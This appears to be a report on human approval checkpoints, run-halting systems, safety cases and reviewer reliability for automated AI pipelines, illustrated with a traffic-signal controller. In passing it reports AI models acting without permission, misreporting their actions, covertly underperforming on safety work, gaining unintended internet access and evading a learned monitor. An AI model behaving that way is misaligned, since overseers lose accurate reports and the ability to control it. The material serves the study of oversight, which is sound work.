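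On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

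OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In September it was still putting the guidelines into practice. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

### Alarms during the run

Approvals can't be scheduled for unexpected events, so people have to supervise the run itself. The danger is that an alert arrives at night, nobody reads it, and the run continues.

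OpenAI's rules of August 2026 made staff responsible for stopping a run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

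The September guidelines add a rule that if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by the deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. This gives supervision the main advantage of approval, because a run can no longer continue just because nobody answered.

An order to pause must also stop the job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room gives the job an ID, which the job sends with each request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission. After a halt order, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the software refuses further requests. This can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.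 If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

OpenAI put this control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. The traffic shield sits after the generated code for a similar reason.

The 35 seconds start when someone, or a monitoring system, decides to stop the job. If OpenAI's August targets still apply, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and that decision, so the halt would account for about 1% of the delay. Speeding up the investigation would therefore help more than speeding up the halt. A halt also does not undo completed actions, such as an email an agent has already sent.

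When a policy controls equipment on the street, cutting off its output can itself be dangerous. Having no traffic signals at a junction is worse than having badly timed ones, so the signal controller has to switch back to the old timetables when the policy stops.

A paused run stays off until someone approves a restart. The reviewer needs an explanation of what went wrong and the original records, which OpenAI's guidelines would keep in storage that nobody can alter. If a new finding, such as a security hole, undermines a safety case, the guidelines call for a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. Developers should also be able to trace where they later used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade another model, so that they can undo its effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Pauses can be long. In September, OpenAI stopped training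 and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In the traffic project, an alarm could sound when delay falls sharply but fewer vehicles finish their trips. If the engineer on call doesn't respond within 30 minutes, the pipeline saves its work and waits, so the department loses at most a weekend of computing.

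### Release

The release reviewer decides whether this exact policy, with its shield, is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence should include the results on sealed scenarios, the delays for each group, the number of shield corrections and a log of every candidate tested. The reviewer also needs recordings and raw results, because the pipeline's summary can make the results look better than they are. Missing evidence counts as a failure. If nobody responds, the current lights stay in service, so it is safe to wait for a decision.

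Companies sometimes reject a finished model. OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later releases. A rejected traffic policy should likewise go back to a specific stage, with a stated reason so that the engineers know what to fix.

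Approval for one use shouldn't carry over to a wider one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) separates research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. When the model gains wider access, safety has to depend more on its alignment and the controls around it. Evidence that a sandbox holds is therefore useful during research but is little help in deciding whether to release the model to outsiders.

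A staged release also limits how many people are exposed to the new policy. The policy controls a few junctions before it controls all 40, and a person must approve each step separately.

A rollback, or return to an earlier version, works only if that version is ready. The old timetables have to remain stored at every junction, and engineers have to practice the switch. Anyone on duty should be able to order a rollback without permission, but restoring the new policy should require approval. Some effects will outlast the rollback. Drivers who changed their routes during six months of the new policy won't all change back immediately, so the old timetables may perform worse than they used to. If a company withdraws a customer-support agent, the refunds it issued and the records it created will remain.

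### Automatic updates

If every monthly update has to wait for a committee as well as pass the release tests, the controller will often run on old traffic data. The committee could instead approve a range of updates in advance.

US medical device law has a developed version of this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI asks for three parts:

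- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner;
- a protocol that states which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what result counts as a pass, and how the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without another application if it follows the protocol. If an update fails the tests, the manufacturer can't release it. A change beyond the plan generally needs a new application.

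For the traffic controller, the department's plan could allow retraining on new vehicle counts if the reward, limits, observations and shield stay the same. New junctions, new reward terms and looser limits would fall outside the plan. An update inside the plan would still have to pass the full release tests. If the tests don't finish, the current policy stays in use.

Such a plan covers only the changes that people foresaw, and a series of permitted updates can add up to a controller that nobody would have approved at the start. The fairness audit detects part of this drift because it compares every update with the old timetables. The department could also have its plan expire after a year, which would catch more of the drift because someone would then have to review the whole system again.

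### Safety cases and their critics

The release decision has to draw on evidence from every earlier checkpoint, which a safety case can bring together. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe what goes into one. It starts with a claim about a particular system in particular conditions. Engineers list the hazards (possible sources of harm), eliminate those they can, and make the others less likely or less severe. They then record the remaining risk and name someone who accepts it. The argument connects each claim to its evidence, often in a diagram.

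Here is a fragment for the traffic controller:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The controller is safe enough to run three junctions for 60 days |
| Hazard | Two conflicting roads get a green light together |
| Argument | The shield checks every command after all generated code, so no policy can cause this while the shield works |
| Evidence | The rules and model behind the shield; a test in which engineers sent a conflicting command and the shield blocked it |
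| Remaining risk | The shield's hardware fails; the head of road safety accepts this because the junction then switches to its old timetable |

The argument row is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for AI safety cases because it links evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. In the traffic project, someone has to argue that the simulator sends ambulances along realistic routes at realistic times. Otherwise, 52,981 simulated days without a blocked ambulance do not show that ambulances will get through. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a full safety case for a frontier model could easily run to hundreds of pages.

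Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing. In established industries, the safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. They argue that AI developers borrowed the name but mostly used it for an argument, written at the end, that the company tested the model, found nothing unacceptable, and can therefore release it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Writing the safety case at the end can lead to "paper safety", in which the document justifies a decision the company has already made. They also object to writing separate cases for separate phases, since choices in one phase affect risks in another.

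Developers can answer half of this criticism by pointing out that practice has begun to change. OpenAI's guidelines require the argument before reinforcement learning, and a new finding can invalidate it during the run. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The other half of the criticism still stands, because pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge, is over before reinforcement learning starts, and separate guidelines for training and use keep the division that Feakins and colleagues dislike.

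Another reply is that the comparison with engines doesn't hold. An engineer can explain why each part of an engine has its shape, but nobody chose the individual numbers in a neural network, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may struggle with such systems. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that, for a highly capable AI system, even these steps run into unsolved scientific problems. If Long is right, starting the safety case earlier won't be enough to make it convincing.

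Westover (2026) makes a more hostile criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. In Westover's view, reviewers will therefore rely on unprincipled judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and may approve a dangerous model. Westover would rather slow AI development directly, for example by restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Supporters of safety cases can answer that a written argument at least gives a dissenter or an auditor a specific claim to challenge. That helps only if a successful challenge can stop the run, so the veto matters more than the quality of the document.

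The traffic controller is a much easier case. Its boundary covers 40 junctions and the software that runs them, and the department can list most of the conditions it will operate under. Following Feakins and colleagues' advice, the department should start the safety case at the first checkpoint and add to it at each later one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may tend to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop the system in a safe state.

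Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human supervision but doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, except that two people must separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It also doesn't require approval checkpoints during training, so a company could comply with the article and still let a pipeline write its own reward function. Other parts of the Act do require risk management throughout the system's life.

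The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of these duties. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management. It is debatable whether a policy that only times traffic lights is a safety component, but a city in the EU would be wise to assume that it is.

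The Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

### A checkpoint plan for the traffic controller

The department's plan fits on a page. Where two or more people decide, each has a veto.

| Checkpoint | Who decides | Grounds for rejection | If nobody answers |
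|---|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Head of transport | A known harm has no limit | Nothing starts |
| Reward | Senior traffic engineer | The reward misranks any of 20 pairs of simulated days | The last approved reward stays |
| Simulator | Engineer from outside the project | Simulated queues differ from recorded ones by more than 10% | The new version stays out |
| Full run of 200 candidates | Project lead and head of road safety | The trial run breaks a limit, or the dissent has no answer | The request lapses after five working days |
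| Alarm in training | Engineer on call | The engineer can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The run pauses |
| Release | Heads of transport and road safety, and the ambulance service | The policy fails any part of the release rule or the fairness audit | The current lights stay |
| Automatic update | Nobody, if it fits the yearly plan and passes every release test; otherwise the release reviewers | The update falls outside the plan or fails a test | The current policy stays |

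Release then happens in four stages, and the release reviewers approve each move:

1. For two weeks, the policy reads the live sensors and proposes light changes, while the old timetables control the lights.
2. It controls three junctions for 60 days.
3. It controls twelve junctions for another 60 days, including some in the district that did worst in the fairness audit.
4. It controls all 40 junctions, with an operator on duty who can stop it.

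A junction returns to its old timetable if it loses contact with the shield for ten seconds or if the operator presses stop. Every junction in the city returns to its old timetable at the first event that counts as a grave day under the release rule. Before switching, a junction completes any walk signal and the 15 seconds of red that follow. Engineers practice the switch at one junction every month, at night. After a real rollback, the policy stays off until the release reviewers have read the records and approved its return. It then starts again with three junctions.

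## How reliable reviewers are and how to improve review

The department's checkpoint plan works only if reviewers notice the faults they are shown. Studies find that people often miss faults, and that the share they catch depends heavily on what they are asked to review and how much of it they have already approved.

### Why people approve bad work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Expertise reduces it but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A release reviewer who starts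 with the pipeline's own summary faces a similar risk of accepting its mistakes.

Frequent approval requests cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some things. Many have also stopped reviewing commands altogether, as a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

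Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out what people miss when they review permission requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't change with session length.

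The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for a product change. But more careful users could catch several times the testers' 13.6% and still miss most of the dangerous commands. The classifier would still let through 11% of them, as Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

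Both problems are reasons to use checkpoints that come up rarely and cover a whole plan. The 39% is a rejection rate, though, and some of those users may have simply wanted a different plan rather than caught a problem.

### Green's objection to required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, partly because of automation bias. Second, the policies make it easier for agencies to justify adopting flawed or controversial algorithms, because a person is nominally in charge. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm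 at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of the tendency to trust a system too much, but an overseer who is aware of it can still approve a dangerous command.

People do catch errors when the review gives them enough information to check against. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a software fault had miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to staff. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which could give them a reason to disagree with the score. A tester who sees one line of code in the middle of a task has very little information for judging it.

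Green's argument is therefore strongest against untested oversight. It puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on a checkpoint, but it doesn't show that all review fails. For the traffic project, the department should know what share of faults its reviewers catch before it counts their approval as evidence in the safety case.

### Trial without Error

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human intervention as a safeguard during reinforcement learning. They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, and used three Atari video games. In each, they declared some outcome catastrophic:

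| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The scheme worked like this:

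1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent lost points.
2. The researchers used the record of these decisions to train a classifier, the Blocker, that predicts whether the person would block an action. They set it to block whenever in doubt.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

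The Blocker, a shield learned from examples instead of built from written rules, has to stay on permanently. In Pong, the agent kept attempting the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes even after it had mastered the game, because further training made it forget how bad the move was.

The game Road Runner shows how a learned reviewer, the Blocker, can fail. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training examples. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

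Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames that the human overseers had labeled and found mistakes. Twenty minutes of corrections and retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The overseers were two of the researchers, watching a simple game for a few hours, and the automated reviewer still learned their errors.

The labor scales badly for a reason that applies to other kinds of review. The time a person has to spend is

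C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that good would have taken 110 days of watching to teach the Blocker the same simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which the dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, they estimated at least a year.

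The safer the policy, the longer a person has to watch before seeing anything go wrong. If a traffic policy has one catastrophic day in 10,000, collecting 120 examples takes 1.2 million simulated days. Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes deliberately, which the scenario searches described earlier can do, and calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar situations. The method also assumes that someone can avert the catastrophe at the last moment, as a driver often can by braking. An operator who sees gridlock forming is probably already too late to prevent it.

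Robotics researchers have since tried to automate more of the monitoring. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to take over from the robot's policy, what to do instead and when to give control back, and a person remains only as a backup. This saves the operator time, but the interventions they still have to make are rare and unexpected.

### Can models judge open-ended work?

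The classifier in Anthropic's study had to recognize clearly dangerous commands. Checkpoints also involve less clear-cut questions, such as whether a reward function captures what the city wants. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how models handle that sort of judgment. It tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The test consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst about 41%, while guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even the best result is only narrowly better than guessing. In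 a November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so progress on other tasks hasn't carried over to this one.

Two of the models' errors matter for any automated reviewer. Swapping the order in which a model saw the two proposals changed its stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A reviewer with this bias would approve the first traffic policy, because the policy does exactly what the department asked for in its one sentence.

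The human judgments in the comparison are unreliable too. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences before any discussion, barely better than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 49% across all judgments and 68% among those in which the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. Unlike the models, the researchers could talk to a colleague and revise their scores. One reader, commenting on *TASTE*, doubts that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

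Research proposals are harder to judge than most of what the traffic department reviews, because nobody can run them in a simulator. But reviewing a task description or a reward is open-ended in the same way, and a model's approval of either should count for very little.

### Validating a judge before it becomes the reward

When an automated judge grades responses during training, its mistakes can also shape the policy. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check such a judge before and during training. Jev is a commercial model that reads a response and returns p, the probability that it is harmful. The policy, a small language model, earns a reward of 1 − p for each response to a harmful request.

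Jev's confidence is c = max(p, 1 − p). If c is below a threshold τ, a stronger model can decide instead. With τ = 0.93, a response with p = 0.3 has a confidence of 0.7 and goes to the stronger model. One with p = 0.02 passes with a confidence of 0.98, and nobody looks at it again. If it is in fact harmful, it is a confident miss. The validation has four stages:

1. Before training, the team fixes the question that the judge answers and sets τ to the lowest value at which at least 95% of confident verdicts are right. They used 100 labeled examples for this.
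2. They compare the judge with human labels on existing responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. During training, two other models that play no part in the reward measure how much harm the judge confidently passes. A clear fall is a pass, a clear rise is a failure, and anything else goes to the last stage.
4. Two people label 200 responses from the end of training.

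If the supplier updates the judge, the team repeats the second and third stages and checks that τ still meets the rule. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents, so cost is little reason to skip this.

When the reward was the probability itself, the rate of harmful responses that the judge confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, and in seven the drop was clear enough to count as a success. In the main run, the rate fell from 1.48% of responses to harmful requests to 0.54%. When the team instead rounded the reward to 1 or 0, the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both of those policies still looked safer than the original model on a standard benchmark, so a team that relied on the benchmark would have accepted a reward that was increasing the harm the judge missed.

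The human audit showed that one of the measuring models had greatly exaggerated the problem. People judged only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and this model had flagged to be harmful. The audit also showed that a stronger second judge wouldn't have helped much. People labeled ten of the confidently passed responses harmful. The model that handled uncertain cases caught none of the ten when it scored them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

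The audit sampled only the last 50 steps of training, so it shows the level of confident misses at the end but not whether they were rising. It covered two runs with one base model and left two of the four undecided runs unchecked. The two annotators' agreement score was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never both labeled the same confident miss harmful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges miss cases that people are also unsure about. Ten contested cases are too few to rank judges reliably, but they are enough to show that a second model can't be relied on to fix the problem.

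An automated reviewer also depends on what it gets to read. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models' visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what they are doing. Newer models' reports aren't necessarily more complete. In documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that both models left known obstacles out of their reports more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did.

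### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

If a reviewer approves 40 policies in a row, the approval record doesn't show whether all 40 were good or the reviewer missed every fault. The most direct way to find out is to plant known faults, as Anthropic's vendor did.

In the traffic project, an engineer from outside the team could plant faults in some real review packages. For example, one package might have a cost function that caps waiting times at 60 seconds, and another might have a simulator in which buses never stop. Reviewers would know that there are planted faults but not where they are. The software has to withdraw every altered package before the next stage, whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so approving it never caused anything dangerous to run.

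Suppose the department plants 50 faults over a year, and its reviewer catches 30 of them:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the figures | 20 | 19 |
| Visible only in recordings | 15 | 9 |
| Something missing from the package | 15 | 2 |
| All | 50 | 30 |

The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 46% to 74%. This reviewer checks numbers well but almost never notices an omission, which is more useful to know than the average. Adding the first checkpoint's list of unmentioned measurements to every package might help more than telling the reviewer again to be vigilant.

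The share of planted faults that a reviewer catches can also be used to estimate how many real faults the reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer caught 60% of planted faults and found 12 real ones in the same year. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real faults, and the reviewer missed 8. The true number is probably higher, because engineers can plant only the faults that someone has thought of.

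Some packages should contain no planted fault, because a reviewer who rejects every package also catches every fault. In the Jev study, the model that handled uncertain cases caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses in those cases but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

Planted faults can improve a reviewer as well as measure one. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen its classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Like sealed scenarios, the withheld attacks help show whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar cases. A human reviewer who sees the same planted faults every year will get very good at finding them, but not necessarily at finding others.

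### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the department adds a second reviewer who also catches 60% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. The first reviewer missed 20 of the 50 planted faults, and the second would find 12 of those.

In general, the combined rate is

c₁ + (1 − c₁) × m,

where c₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and m is the second reviewer's catch rate among the faults that the first one missed. The second reviewer's overall rate doesn't appear in this formula at all.

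| Errors | m | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 84% |
| Partly shared | 25% | 70% |
| Identical | 0% | 60% |

The department can measure m by giving both reviewers the same planted faults. Suppose each reviewer catches 30 of the 50 faults, and 25 of those are the same. The second reviewer has then caught 5 of the 20 faults that the first missed, so m is 25% and the pair catches 35 in total. Of the 15 faults that both missed, 12 are omissions, because both reviewers read the same package and neither could see what had been left out of it.

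Real reviewers do miss some of the same problems. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 expected at their average refusal rate of 13.6%. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have required 1,053 extra human decisions. Automated judges also make some of the same errors. Two open safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three.

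Adding a different kind of reviewer therefore helps more than adding another good one of the same kind. The first reviewer could read the reward code and the results while the second watches recordings and reads the raw logs. This is partly why the ambulance service takes part in the department's release decision, since its officers will ask about ambulances whether or not the package mentions them. Each reviewer should record a verdict before seeing the other's. Otherwise the second may defer to the first, and m drops toward zero. They can compare notes afterwards, but if both are still unsure, the results from *TASTE* suggest that discussion alone won't make their judgment reliable.

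### What reviewers see and how much of it

People are best placed to notice faults that scores don't show, such as the humanoid robot throwing its package instead of pushing it. For the traffic policy, the reviewer should watch the worst episode on each measure outside the reward, such as the longest pedestrian wait, and a few episodes drawn at random. The pipeline shouldn't choose which recordings the reviewer sees.

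Random draws are also the only way to estimate how many problems an alarm misses. Suppose the monitoring system covers 40 junctions for a year, or 14,600 junction-days, and flags 200 of those days. Engineers confirm a real problem in 50 of the flagged days, then review 300 unflagged days at random and find problems in 3. That 1% rate suggests about 144 problem days among the 14,400 unflagged ones, so the alarm would be catching about a quarter of the problems. The estimate is very rough because it rests on three cases, and the true number of missed problem days could be anywhere from about 30 to 400. A checkpoint that sends people only the cases a judge is uncertain about has the same gap, because they never see the problems the judge confidently misses.

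Each approval should come with a written reason that names the evidence the reviewer relied on. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people held accountable for their decisions made fewer automation errors. A reason such as "Watched the stadium evening at junctions 12 and 31; no pedestrian waited more than 80 seconds" is better than "Looks fine" because someone else can check it. Asking for the reason before showing the pipeline's recommendation also helps, because the reviewer then has a view to compare with the recommendation.

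Reviewers' workload also needs a limit. Anthropic's testers did poorly from the start of a session and much worse after 50 requests. The department could give each reviewer at most one full package a day and let the shield and tool permissions handle single actions, where people did worst. Anything over the limit would have to wait, and that delay is a drawback. If reviewers catch a smaller share of planted faults during a busy month, the department should lower the limit or add a reviewer before it accepts more approvals from the same people.

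## What the safeguards cost in time and where to spend it

Limiting each reviewer's workload protects the quality of review but makes finished work wait. How much time automation still saves depends on how long review takes compared with the manual work the pipeline replaces.

### A time budget

The figures here are invented. Suppose a manual cycle, from task description to approved policy, takes 10 working days, 9 of engineering and 1 of review. A pipeline cuts the engineering to half a day. Without review, the cycle is 20 times faster. With review, it takes 1.5 days and is 6.7 times faster. If the pipeline makes the engineering s times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

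10 / (9/s + 1),

which stays below 10 however large s becomes. Computer engineers call this kind of ceiling Amdahl's law.

Review took up 10% of the manual cycle and takes up 67% of the automated one, although it is no slower than before. A manager who wants more speed will look at review first, because halving it would save as much time as eliminating all the remaining engineering.

The comparison also overstates the pipeline's speed advantage, because the 9 days of engineering included informal checks that the pipeline skips. If replacing those checks takes a second day of review, the pipeline's cycle lasts 2.5 days and is only 4 times faster than the manual one.

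### What happens when cases queue

The budget assumes that the reviewer is free when a case arrives. Suppose instead that one reviewer serves several projects and can handle four small cases a day, such as a new reward term or a repaired simulator. In the standard single-server model, cases arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the reviewer takes cases in order. With λ arrivals a day and a capacity of μ cases a day, the average wait before review starts is

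W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

| Arrivals per day | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 days | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 days | 2.3 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 4.75 days | 18 |

If four cases arrive each day, the review queue grows without limit. A reviewer needs some idle time because hours left unused in a quiet period can't be saved for a later burst of cases.

Suppose the day of review in the time budget consists of four such cases, which the reviewer must decide one after another. If three cases arrive a day, waiting adds 3 days and the cycle takes 4.5 days. If 3.8 cases arrive a day, waiting adds 19 days and the cycle takes 20.5 days, twice as long as the manual process.

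At 3.8 arrivals a day, a second reviewer who shares the queue would cut the wait from 4.75 days to about 35 minutes. If both reviewers have to approve every case, the second doesn't shorten the queue at all, so the department should reserve double approval for a few decisions, such as release.

Spending less time on each case is an easier way to shorten the queue, but it is dangerous. If the reviewer spends 96 minutes on each case instead of two hours, capacity rises to five cases a day and the average wait falls to 0.63 days. Nobody has to cancel a checkpoint, and the approval records look the same as before.

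### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost if

q × c × L > K.

q is the probability that a fault is present, and c is the share of such faults that the check catches. The department can estimate c by planting faults. L is the loss avoided by catching the fault at this point. If a later test would have caught the fault, L includes only the extra cost of finding it later. K is the cost of the check, including staff time, delay and false alarms.

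For the traffic controller, delay has a price. If vehicles pass through the 40 junctions 600,000 times a day and the new policy saves 5 seconds each time, every day without it costs drivers 833 hours. At €12 an hour, that is €10,000. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Check | q | c | L | Expected saving | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test that the shield blocks conflicting green lights | 0.1% | 99% | €5,000,000 | €4,950 | €10 |
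| Engineer's review of the reward before training | 30% | 60% | €100,000 | €18,000 | €5,500 |
| Meeting of the release reviewers about a routine update | 0.5% | 40% | €500,000 | €1,000 | €3,500 |

The shield test is worth running on every release package because it costs almost nothing, even though the fault it catches is rare. The reward review takes half a day, which costs €5,000 in delay and €500 in staff time. If the engineer misses a bad reward, the fairness audit will probably find it later, and the department will lose ten days to retraining and new tests.

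The meeting isn't worth its cost. The update has already passed every release test, and at an assumed 0.5% chance that it still has a serious fault, the meeting's expected saving is €1,000. Three officials need five days to find a time to meet. The current policy keeps running during the delay, but the update would save another 0.2 seconds per vehicle, worth €400 a day. With €1,500 of staff time, the total cost is €3,500. If 2% of updates had a serious fault, the expected saving would be €4,000 and the meeting would be worth holding. The department can't be sure of the 0.5% in the first year, so it could hold the meetings until it has a record of enough updates to estimate the rate.

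The rule treats every loss as a sum of money, but a city may not be willing to put a price on irreversible harms. Such a city would keep the shield test even if it cost €6,000. For these harms, the department should require the check and use the rule only to choose the cheapest way of doing it.

### Ways to keep most of the speed

The first way is to match the review to the risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a scheme that applies the strictest security to work with cyber models and with Astra, which the company thought might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. The scheme also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as another model, Sol.

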